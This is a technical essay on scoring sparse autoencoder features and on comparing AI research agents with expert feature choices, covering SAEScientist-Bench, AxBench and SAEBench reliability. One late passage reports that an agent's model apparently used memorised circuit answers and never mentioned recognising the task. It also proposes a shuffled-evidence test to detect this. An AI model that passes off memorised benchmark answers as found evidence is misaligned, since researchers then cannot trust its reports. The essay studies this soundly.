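This gives 78.2 for the reference and 45.1 for 49607. The reference is still clearly more prominent, but 49607 no longer scores close to zero. Calculating the score also doesn't require a reference feature, so a poor reference can't inflate it.

How to average ranks across texts is a separate choice. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) examines this choice for systems that rank possible missing facts in a database. An ordinary mean gives most weight to the worst ranks, and a harmonic mean gives most weight to the best. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, lies between them. The table applies these averages and the median to the feature that ranks 13th on seven texts and is inactive on one, using the benchmark's formula.

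| Method | Average rank | Rank score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (the benchmark's) | 16,395 | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean | 41 | 48.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 14.9 | 93.3 |
| Median | 13 | 100 |

The silent text doesn't affect the median, which would still be 13 if three of the eight texts were silent. The median is safe only if researchers also report how many positive texts failed to activate the feature. The geometric mean still penalizes a silent text somewhat, but no single text determines the score.

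Neither would raise the score of 49607 much, because its rank is consistently in the hundreds on full sentences. On the five longest Portuguese texts in GPT-5.6 Sol's last experiment, it ranked between 188 and 690. Its score is low because of the division by a reference rank of 13, so the logarithmic scale raises it more than a different average would.

### Combining the components

In a plain average, a high score on one component can offset a zero on another. A feature that matched the reference on rank and selectivity but had no effect in steering would score (100 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 66.7, which is higher than feature 49607's score.

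Wu and colleagues avoid this in AxBench by using a harmonic mean. A language model grades each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the combined grade as

$$\frac{3}{\text{instruction}^{-1} + \text{concept}^{-1} + \text{fluency}^{-1}}$$

and then take an ordinary mean over the answers. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 0 would average 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. This suits steered answers well, because a fluent answer without the concept is a failure, and so is gibberish that contains it.

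A harmonic mean would be a poor way to combine the benchmark's three scores. For feature 49607 it would be about 11, because nearly all the weight would go to the rank score. A harmonic mean makes sense only when a near-zero score on any component should disqualify the feature.

The median is another option when some component scores are extreme. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a median depends only on how many scores lie above and below the middle, not on their size. With only three components, the median ignores too much, because the feature that matches the reference but can't steer would have a median of 100.

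*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how language models use financial tools, averages nine components and checks its ranking in several ways. One check replaces the mean with the median, and another recalculates the mean with each component left out in turn. The second check works well even with three components. For Portuguese, the reference leads feature 49607 by 46 points without selectivity and by 48 without steering, but it falls behind by 1.9 without rank, so its lead depends entirely on how much prominence should count.

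Reporting each measure separately avoids having to settle that question for every reader. Karvonen and colleagues recommend evaluating SAEs with diverse measures because no single ideal measure exists. The same reasoning applies to individual features, especially since Wang and colleagues found only a weak association between interpretability and steering when they compared whole SAEs.

### The case for keeping rank

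Tan and colleagues argue that a feature can be highly selective yet too weak to be a primary representation of its concept. AUROC doesn't measure this weakness because it depends only on the ranking of the activations, not their size. Because all directions have length 1, a feature's activation is the length of what it adds to the rebuilt state. On the benchmark's Portuguese sentences, the reference feature contributes about three and a half times as much as feature 49607.

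A feature's prominence matters for some uses. Someone who wants to remove Portuguese from the model's state would want the features that contribute most to it. A weak feature is also harder to find by listing the strongest activations, and a small change in the text could stop it from activating. If the task is to find the feature that best represents a concept, as it is in the benchmark, it makes sense to take prominence into account.

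The objection to ranking features by activation size is that sizes aren't fully comparable between features. Droste and colleagues divide each effect by the affected feature's standard deviation, because some features have much larger or more variable activations than others. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, add that a standard SAE's activations grow with the overall size of the model's state, as well as with how well the state matches the feature. Features that mainly detect size can therefore rank high on texts about any topic.

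A high rank also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. The Portuguese reference ranks only 13th on average, so about a dozen features typically activate more strongly, and some of them may have little to do with Portuguese. Only a removal test could show whether the model relies more on feature 41424 than on feature 49607.

Rank is therefore worth keeping as a measure of prominence, but it shouldn't be the only test of whether a feature is a good answer. The raw average rank is more useful than the benchmark's score because readers can interpret it without knowing how well the reference did.

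### Reporting a result

A report on a submitted feature could follow this order:

1. **Identify both features.** Name the concept, the dictionary and the two feature numbers, and say whether they match. If they don't, give the signed cosine and the correlation of activations, with a separate correlation for the positive texts.
2. **Give the components.** Report selectivity with the number of pairs lost, steering with the scale used, and the average rank of both features. Add the number of positive texts on which each feature was silent.
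3. **Put the quality of the steered answers beside the steering score.** Include the share of degenerate answers and the average for task preservation. For Portuguese, task preservation averages 3.53 out of 4 for feature 49607, about 3.1 for the reference and 3.05 for 27283.
4. **Read some of the answers.** When Gemma had to write a four-line poem, it wrote four lines with 49607, six with the reference and eleven with 27283. GPT-4o gave all three poems full marks for task preservation.
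5. **Give the composite last.** Show its formula, recalculate it without each component in turn, and say whether the order of the features changes.

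## How AI agents compared with the expert choices

SAEScientist-Bench is the fullest use of an expert reference set so far. Tan and colleagues gave its 20 tasks to ten AI agents and scored the submitted features alongside the Expert features. The Expert features scored higher on average on all three measures, by a small margin for selectivity and a large one for steering. But the agents had no tool for steering, and no human attempted the tasks under the same conditions, so the gap is hard to interpret as a difference in skill.

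### The experiment

Each agent was a language model running in a harness, the software that lets a model call tools and work in several steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ran in Codex and the other eight ran in Cursor, so a difference between a Codex agent and a Cursor agent can come from the harness as well as the model.

The agent received a description of the concept, the names of the model and the SAE, the layer and the dictionary size. It did not see the reference feature or the test texts. It could send its tool up to 64 texts per request, and it decided how many requests to make and when to stop. It had a limit of 60 minutes and no network access.

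Every agent searched three times for every task, which gives 10 × 20 × 3 = 600 searches, or "episodes". Together the agents made 4,873 requests, about eight per search.

### The scores

The table gives each agent's average over the three runs. Its last column averages only selectivity and steering.

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Without rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 78.3 |
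| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 60.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 60.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 53.7 |
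| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 52.0 |

Kimi K3 has the highest overall score, but its lead over the next two agents is less than a point. The standard deviation of the overall score between runs was 1.87 for Kimi K3 and 2.20 for Claude Sonnet 5, so three runs aren't enough to establish which of the three agents is best.

The agents' order depends even more on the rank score. Without it, the top five agents are within 1.5 points of each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol moves from seventh place to fifth. Sol often chose features that were selective but activated weakly, as it did for Portuguese. The Expert lead remains without the rank score, shrinking only from 19.7 points to 16.7.

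The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Eight of the 20 tasks are about professional documents, such as earnings reports and job postings, and Kimi K3's overall score averages 82.7 on these, against 73.4 for Claude Opus 5. On the four tasks about specialised reports, such as weather forecasts and clinical symptoms, Opus 5 leads 71.5 to 53.1. If the benchmark's four categories counted equally, Opus 5 would come first with 65.0 and Kimi K3 second with 64.1.

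The agents do worst on languages, although a language is one of the easiest concepts to define and test. The ten agents average 44.0 overall on the six language tasks and 68.9 on the professional ones. Their average Steering score for languages is 16.7, and most agents score zero for Spanish. At least some language features steer very well, since the Expert feature for Portuguese scores 85.00 on Steering.

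Tan and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.8 between the overall score and a general index of model ability for four of the agents. Four models are too few to support much of a conclusion, since a random ordering would give a correlation at least that high one time in six.

### How the agents searched

The agents searched very differently. The table gives averages per search, except in the last two columns. "Returned to listing" is the share of searches in which an agent went back to listing strong features after it had started testing candidates.

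| Agent | Requests | Different texts | Features tested | Returned to listing | Tasks with the same choice in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 38.9 | 32.0 | 16.7% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 | 61.7% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.8 | 51.2 | 13.6 | 36.7% | 35% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 75.0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 37.5 | 16.1 | 20.0% | 45% |
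| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20.7 | 83.4 | 67.3 | 88.3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 115.1 | 20.2 | 65.0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9 | 51.4 | 22.8 | 25.0% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.3 | 32.5 | 40.0 | 13.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.1 | 87.9 | 21.9 | 63.3% | 30% |

Sol wrote the most texts and tested them on fairly few candidates, while Opus 5 tested about four times as many candidates on fewer texts. Kimi K3 wrote comparatively few texts and tested comparatively few candidates. In its Portuguese search, it reached the reference feature, 41424, in only four requests. It rejected another candidate, feature 85098, because 85098 had an activation of 26.92 on a Catalan text, compared with only 0.71 for 41424.

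Agents that searched more did not reliably score higher. The rank correlation with the overall score is −0.21 for the number of texts and 0.16 for the number of features tested. With only ten agents, neither correlation is distinguishable from chance.

### Where the searches went wrong

An agent can miss the reference feature because the feature never appears in a list, because the agent doesn't test it, or because the agent tests it and prefers another. Tan and colleagues give the counts for two agents, each with 60 searches. The last row is the number of searches left after subtracting the other three rows.

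| Outcome | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the reference | 25 | 24 |
| Tested the reference but chose another feature | 27 | 9 |
| Saw the reference but didn't test it | 5 | 21 |
| Never saw the reference | 3 | 6 |

When the agents missed the reference feature, they had usually found it in their search but failed to pick it from the candidates. It came up in 57 of Opus 5's searches and 54 of Sonnet 5's, which covered a dictionary of 131,072 features.

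Opus 5 tested six times as many features as Sonnet 5, yet the two agents scored within 0.7 points of each other on both selectivity and steering. These scores give little support to the conclusion that careful testing determines success, which Tan and colleagues draw. They regard Opus 5 as the more rigorous agent because it usually tested the reference before deciding, but testing a candidate helps only if the agent then reads the result correctly.

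In one of its Portuguese searches, Opus 5 submitted a feature that its own test had ruled out. It wrote a short passage about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English, which was a good test because only the language changed. The feature, 114418, had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. A feature that responds more to English than to Portuguese can't be a Portuguese feature. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with the symptom-free patient history.

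Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and Luna chose feature 68458 for Portuguese, a mistake they could have avoided by testing one more text. Sol also considered this feature. Its activation was 33.83 on a Portuguese passage about a Sunday morning but zero on a Portuguese request for a restaurant table, and Sol chose a different feature.

In a few cases, an agent rejected the reference for a feature that was at least as good, but these seem to be exceptions. In 13 of the 20 tasks, every agent missed the reference at least once, and the ten agents chose it in only 30 of 390 searches. The features they chose instead had average Steering scores between 9.5 and 20.4, depending on the agent. Tan and colleagues don't give the Expert average for these 13 tasks, but it must be at least 35. The Expert features total 1,155 Steering points across all 20 tasks (20 × 57.75), and the other seven tasks can contribute at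 most 700 (7 × 100), which leaves at least 455 for the 13.

### How repeatable the choices were

The agents chose the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks, which may suggest that they often didn't understand the concept well. Their average scores varied less than their choices, because good and bad choices partly cancel out over 20 tasks. Opus 5's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.41, although it repeated its choice on fewer than half the tasks.

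Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most consistent agent but had the second-lowest Steering score, so consistency did not guarantee good choices. Grok 4.6's inconsistency could have been useful, because its three attempts at a task often included a feature that steered much better than the other two. Picking the best of the three for every task would have raised Grok's Steering score from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half of the gap to the Expert features. It would have raised Gemini's score by only 4.23 points.

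This calculation uses the same instructions to pick each winner and to score it, so the real benefit would be somewhat smaller. Grok's searches had still found many features that steer well, but it lacked a way to recognise them.

### What the gap to the Expert features means

The agents' tool reported only activations. An agent could check whether a feature fired on Portuguese, but it couldn't add the feature's direction to Gemma and read the answer. Tan and colleagues interpret the low Steering scores as a weakness in finding features with causal effects. Working from activations alone, these agents usually chose features that steer poorly. The scores don't measure how the agents would do if they could run a steering test, which is the obvious next step for anyone who wants a feature that steers.

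The Expert features may have had an advantage over the agents' choices. Each came with a steering scale already set, which suggests that somebody had steered with it. If curators dropped candidates that steered badly, the remaining features had passed a test that the agents couldn't run.

Better use of activations would still have helped the agents. In one round of Portuguese searches, seven of the ten agents submitted a feature with a Steering score of zero. They chose three different features between them, each with an AUROC of about 0.7 on the benchmark's texts. The three features that steered well all had an AUROC above 0.95, so in this task a more careful activation test would have removed every feature that failed at steering.

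The selectivity gap is only six points, and some of it may come from reusing the texts that confirmed the Expert features.

The Expert score of 85.56 comes from finished reference features, but the experiment compares it with single attempts by agents. No researcher did the agents' task with the same tool and an hour per concept, and Tan and colleagues don't say how long the curation took. A fair human baseline would need several researchers working under the agents' conditions, preferably with repeated searches, since people may be inconsistent too.

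The comparison also lacks a simple automatic baseline. A short program could take one set of contrasting texts, rank every feature in the dictionary by AUROC and return the top one. If it did as well as the agents, their many rounds of testing would have added little.

### Other comparisons between agents and people

No other 2026 test found so far gives agents the same task and compares their choices with expert features on this scale. The closest is a small trial by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, whose agent found two of the four neurons that human researchers had identified. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an agent that was asked to find interesting features in an SAE for Evo 2, a model of genomes. The features it returned included one related to ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already discovered. This shows that an agent can pick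 the same feature as human researchers without being given a concept to look for, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Other tests compare agents with people on related work, such as grouping or explaining features already found. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features by meaning, using written descriptions of the features. They compared its groups with human ones on 15 prompts. A second model then read a description of each group and tried to pick out its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% to 93.4% for the automatic ones. This test favours the automatic groups, because they were formed from the same kind of description used to score them. When the model had to recognise texts that activate the group, the difference nearly disappeared,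 with 81.8% for the human groups and 81.7% to 84.2% for the automatic ones.

Agents may also judge explanations about as well as people do. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system and two researchers separately decided whether explanations of 40 SAE features were plausible. The system agreed with one researcher on 38 features and with the other on 37. The researchers agreed with each other on 37.

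Two studies of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task in a model, help explain the benchmark's results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small models built from known programs, so they didn't need an expert to judge the answers. The best agent assigned the correct role to 79% of components, and another described the whole task correctly in 83% of cases. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses from what they observed. They failed more often when testing them, through incomplete test plans, faulty code or hypotheses they never resolved. Opus 5's bakery texts fit this pattern, since the idea was good and the mistake came afterwards.

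*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) scored an agent against published human explanations of six circuits. The agent designed its own experiments, making about 14 tool calls per component, but did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. This result makes the missing baseline in SAEScientist-Bench more important.

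In some of the disagreements, the experts were wrong. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token got the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. To compare the human and automatic groupings without relying on either, they swapped the weights of pairs of components and measured how much the model's predictions changed, since components that do the same job should be interchangeable. By this measure too, the human groupings were better than the agent's average grouping on all five tasks, although the agent's best run beat the human grouping on three.

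An agent may also have memorised the answer. The model behind Haklay and colleagues' agent, when asked directly, listed the components of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, including their layer and head numbers. It never mentioned recognising the task during the experiment. Blocking network access, as Tan and colleagues did, doesn't prevent a model from using memorised answers. Models have probably memorised few of the benchmark's feature numbers, but the one for cats belongs to a public preset, and every agent got the same Steering score on that task.

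Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was remembering answers by gradually replacing the experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy held up at moderate levels of noise and fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was relying at least partly on the evidence. The same test would work on SAEScientist-Bench. An agent that still returned feature 62610 for cats when given shuffled activations would be remembering the answer.

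## Comparing sparse autoencoders on the same concepts

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, every agent searched the same SAE on a given task, so differences in score reflect the agents. Researchers can instead compare SAEs by keeping the search method fixed and changing the SAE. This would help anyone choosing between published SAEs for a layer, or testing whether a new kind of SAE represents concepts such as Portuguese or tax filing better than the old kind.

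Because a feature number has no meaning outside its own dictionary, only the concept's wording, the texts and the steering prompts carry over.

### Three ways to carry a concept across

**Experts can repeat the curation in each dictionary**, using the same texts. Every dictionary then gets a carefully chosen feature, and experts can find out if a dictionary has no good feature for a concept. This method favours the dictionary that gets the most attention, perhaps because Neuronpedia already has labels and dashboards for it. Curators should therefore spend equal time on each dictionary, preferably without knowing which design they are searching. The method is also slow, since 20 concepts in four dictionaries require 80 curations.

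Researchers can instead look for the reference feature's closest counterpart in the other dictionary by comparing either directions or activations. Comparing directions works only if both SAEs take their input from the same layer of the same model, because otherwise the directions are in different spaces. Researchers can compare activations between any two SAEs by running both on the same texts.

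Both kinds of matching favour the dictionary in which the experts worked, because the reference matches itself perfectly there. A counterpart in another dictionary also scores higher if it shares the reference's mistakes than if it corrects them. For example, the tax filing reference, 18713, barely responds to the text about Form 4868, so a feature that responded to all the filing texts would look like a poor match.

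Matching features by direction can also favour SAEs with many active features, while matching by activation can favour those with few. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic states with planted features, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. As the number of active features rose, the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones equally well or slightly better. But their activations matched less well in four of the five designs, because unnecessary activations count as errors only when activations are compared.

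**Researchers can score each dictionary's best feature.** They run the same automatic search in every dictionary, take the feature that best separates the shared texts, and measure its selectivity and steering. This needs no reference feature, so it doesn't favour the dictionary a reference came from. However, it favours large dictionaries, which are more likely to contain a feature that fits the texts by chance.

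The effect can be large if the feature is chosen and scored on the same texts. If activations came in random order, as in the earlier calculation, a dictionary of 131,072 features would have a 65% chance of containing a feature with a perfect score on the benchmark's 20 texts, compared with 12% for a dictionary of 16,384. Real activations aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide. Choosing the feature on one set of texts and scoring it on another removes this advantage of larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can also score worse, because it may split a concept across several features where a smaller one represents it with one.

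The third method is the best default. Tan and colleagues' selectivity and steering formulas don't depend on the Expert feature, so they work in any dictionary. Their rank score depends on both the Expert feature and the dictionary's size, so researchers should leave it out. Researchers should also calibrate the steering scale separately for each dictionary. Gemma Scope's directions all have length 1, but an SAE with longer directions would change the model's activations more at the same scale.

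All three methods share a bias toward Gemma Scope. Every concept in the benchmark has an Expert feature in Gemma Scope, so a concept that Gemma Scope lacks had little chance of becoming a task, and a rival dictionary would get no credit for representing it. For a fair comparison, the list of concepts should be written before anyone looks at a dictionary's features.

### How the choice of features changed a verdict

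The rule for choosing features can affect results as much as the SAE itself. In January 2025, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench and compared ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than simple baselines. Many readers took these results to apply to SAEs in general.

That test took its concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for the SAE features. If a label was wrong, the judge looked for a concept that the feature did not represent. A low grade could therefore mean a bad feature, a bad label or both.

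Jørgensen and Hansen separated these explanations in *Steering LLMs?*, published in May 2026. They kept AxBench's grading but chose the features with labelled texts. The texts were posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and the labels were the tags that users had attached, such as "baseball". The selection has six steps:

1. **Measure how often each feature fires.** For every post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Any activation above zero counts, however weak.
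2. **Turn the share into a prediction.** If it exceeds a threshold, the feature "predicts" the tag. They try thresholds from 5% to 95% and keep the one that gives the best score in the next step.
3. **Score each pair of feature and tag.** They use a calibrated F1 score, which corrects for how common the tag is.
4. **Drop rare tags.** A tag must appear on at least 50 posts, because scores for rarer tags are too noisy.
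5. **Drop features that seem unable to steer.** A feature needs an output score of at least 0.001.
6. **Keep the 50 best pairs that remain.**

The calibration in step 3 changes which features win. An ordinary F1 score tends to be higher for common tags, so scores for "baseball" and "Formula 1" aren't comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate what the score would be if every tag were equally common:

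$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here *TP* is the number of tagged posts that the feature catches, *FN* is the number it misses, and *FP* is the number of untagged posts it wrongly flags. The tag's actual frequency is π, and π₀ is the frequency that the calculation uses instead, which is set to 0.001.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so π is 0.01 and *w* is about 10. Each false alarm then counts about ten times. The table compares two imaginary features.

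| Feature | Tagged posts caught | False alarms | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80 of 100 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Narrow | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The broad feature does better on the ordinary score, and the narrow feature does better on the calibrated one. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this because users often mention a subject in passing without tagging it, so many apparent false alarms are really missing tags. These mentions usually take up only a few tokens. The heavy penalty therefore pushes the search towards higher thresholds, at which only posts mainly about the subject count.

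When used to build a reference set, this rule may select a feature that covers only half of a concept, as long as the feature never fires elsewhere. It would also be a poor way to find a feature for a word that appears once in a long text.

### What the rebuttal supports

With features chosen in this way, SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B-IT came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, and about matched it on several forums. SAE steering still scored below prompting on the overall grade, which combines concept, instruction and fluency, but most of that gap disappeared on the concept grade alone. Jørgensen and Hansen plot these grades without listing the averages, so only the order of the methods is clear, not the exact differences between them.

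The following table sets out how the two SAE tests differ. The description of AxBench's tuning is the one that Jørgensen and Hansen give.

| | AxBench | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept | Automatic feature labels | Users' tags |
| Choice of features | By automatic label | 50 best pairs of feature and tag |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | One per feature, from 20 values between 100 and 575 |
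| Instructions | 5 to set the strength, 5 to score | 20, repeatedly split into 15 to set the strength and 5 to score |
| Active features in the SAE | More per token | About 10 or 11 per token |

Several things changed at once, so the improvement doesn't come from feature choice alone. Setting a separate strength for each feature probably helped a lot, because the useful range can be narrow. However, the researchers never scored a strength on the instructions they had used to select it.

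The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part because the LoRA result comes from the original AxBench experiments, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may be because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, in which case SAEs would no longer match it. Only training LoRA on the same tags would settle this.

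The best evidence that feature choice matters comes from a control experiment. The researchers restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their procedure had selected, then compared them with randomly selected features that also had their Neuronpedia labels. The procedure's features still steered better, even without the output-score filter. New labels can't explain that result, but the selected features may represent easier subjects.

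The filter itself made only a modest difference, and so did the number of active features. The second finding is relevant to work by Wang, Hu and colleagues, who, according to Jørgensen and Hansen, found that interpretability and steering were most closely linked in some very sparse SAEs. SAEs with more active features can apparently steer well too, if the selection is good.

The procedure didn't carry over to every model. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using a published set of SAEs for it. The judge also scored some outputs too low and others too high. It gave zero for the concept when a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish. When asked to name a channel about graduate school applications, the model steered with a "dinosaur" feature listed names for a dinosaur channel, and the judge gave it full marks for following the instruction.

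A larger difference from a reference set is that the SAE's results determine which concepts are tested, because the procedure searches all pairs of features and tags and keeps the best 50. This shows that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but someone who needs a feature for tax filing wants to know how well the SAE does on a concept chosen independently of it. Researchers could measure that by applying steps 1 to 3 to a fixed list of concepts and reporting every result, including the failures.

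The choice of trained SAE can reverse a conclusion in the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), selecting SAEs for editing with a rule that takes little compute greatly improved on earlier results for the indirect-object task. So when two papers disagree about SAEs, it helps to first compare how each selected its SAEs and features.

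### The smallest reliable difference

Most researchers use SAEBench, a collection of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, to compare SAEs. Wang and colleagues, for example, used it to measure the interpretability of 90 SAEs (five designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three language models), and used AxBench to measure steering. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of the SAEBench tests to check how reliable their scores are.

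The first check was simple. Chanin ran each test five times on the same published SAE, a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features, and changed only the random seed of the test. Since the SAE stayed the same, any change in its score was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs with one score each must differ by at least

$$\Delta^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

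for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores contain noise. The usual multiplier for 95% is 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, and the larger value of 2.776 allows for that.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying texts with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
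| Classifying texts with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The second row is the closest to what a reference set measures, and its threshold is large compared with some published differences. Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.029 between a trained SAE and one with random directions. On a test of this kind, that gap would not be reliable from one run of each, so their count across 30 comparisons is better evidence than any single pair.

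Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With *S* runs for each SAE, the formula becomes

$$\Delta^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \times s\sqrt{2/S}$$

The formula gives 2.27 *s* for three runs and 1.46 *s* for five. Chanin reports about 1.6 *s* and 1.0 *s*, which are lower than the formula gives, so anyone using the paper should recalculate them.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Two of the tests, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), have a more serious problem than noise. SCR starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. It then removes the features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. TPP removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether this damages the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

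Chanin trained four SAEs of two designs and tested them repeatedly during training. When TPP removed 50 or more features, its score fell during training for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of 10 features, the SCR score fell for two of them. Taken at face value, these results would mean that further training makes an SAE worse.

On the synthetic model, the perfect SAE built from the planted directions had a lower SCR score at the standard setting than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This makes it hard to defend SCR by arguing that longer training really does make some features less useful, for instance because specific features absorb more of the general ones.

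The evidence against TPP is more mixed. At its standard setting, the score had almost no correlation with how well an SAE's directions matched the planted ones (−0.03). When the test removed 500 features, that correlation was 0.60, even though the score falls during training at this setting. The score's correlation with correct firing, however, was −0.49 at this setting. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, which is sensible because their results depend heavily on a setting that few readers check.

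### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually want a benchmark to show whether a small design change improved an SAE. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of one design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the versions that clearly exceeded the noise. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of features in use, which give little information about meaning. The other three are two variants of the 113-dataset test and a measure of whether editing one fact leaves others unchanged.

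For nine scores, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would do this for about 38% of scores, so we would expect this result if the tests couldn't separate these SAEs at all. Different scores also ranked similar SAEs inconsistently, with an average correlation of only 0.08 between rankings, compared with 0.44 when the SAEs were very different. The experiment covers one layer of one language model, and a larger design change might be easier to detect.

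In another check, Chanin shuffled the directions in a working SAE, so that each feature fired on the same texts as before but had another feature's direction. Classification accuracy only fell from 0.858 to 0.857, and the automatic labelling score stayed at 0.790. A reference set that measured only selectivity would also fail to detect the shuffling, and would give full marks to a dictionary whose Portuguese feature steers the model towards something unrelated, such as tax forms. Steering tests are therefore essential when comparing dictionaries, even though they are slower and noisier.

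Selectivity may also be too easy a test to distinguish between good dictionaries. On the synthetic model, almost every trained SAE classified single planted features with over 99% accuracy when the classifier could use 16 SAE features, although the SAEs differed widely in how well they matched the planted directions. The Expert features average 98.92 for selectivity, which leaves equally little room for higher scores. If two dictionaries both reach 99, researchers need harder negative examples to tell which is better.

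### How many concepts a comparison needs

Repeating a test on the same concepts shows only part of the uncertainty. The texts in SAEScientist-Bench are fixed, and Gemma always picks its most likely next token, so a rerun with the same feature and scale would give almost the same answers. The result would look very precise, but it could have been different if the experts had written about a different 20 concepts. Tan and colleagues' ± values have the same limitation, because they describe variation between searches on the same tasks, not between concepts.

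For a comparison of two dictionaries, the natural unit is the concept. Researchers subtract one dictionary's score from the other's for each concept, then calculate the mean and the standard deviation of these differences, $s_d$. With *n* concepts, the mean difference must be at least

$$t_{0.025,\,n-1} \times \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

to be significant at the 95% level. Suppose there are 20 concepts and the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points. Then the threshold is 2.093 × 25 / √20, or about 11.7 points. If one dictionary averages 60 for steering and the other 68, this test can't tell them apart.

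The standard deviation of 25 is an assumption, but it is plausible for steering. For real estate listings, two features from the same dictionary differ from the reference by at least 50 points, while for Portuguese the three good features are within five points of one another. The next table shows how the threshold changes with the number of concepts at a fixed standard deviation of 25.

| Concepts | Smallest distinguishable difference |
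|---|---|
| 10 | 17.9 points |
| 20 | 11.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |

Researchers need roughly four times as many concepts to halve the threshold. Chanin's results show the same benefit. Going from 5 datasets to 113 lowered the smallest reliable difference from 0.035 to 0.004, a factor of about nine. The added datasets alone would explain a factor of nearly five if their errors were independent. The larger test also uses more carefully tuned classifiers, which may account for the rest.

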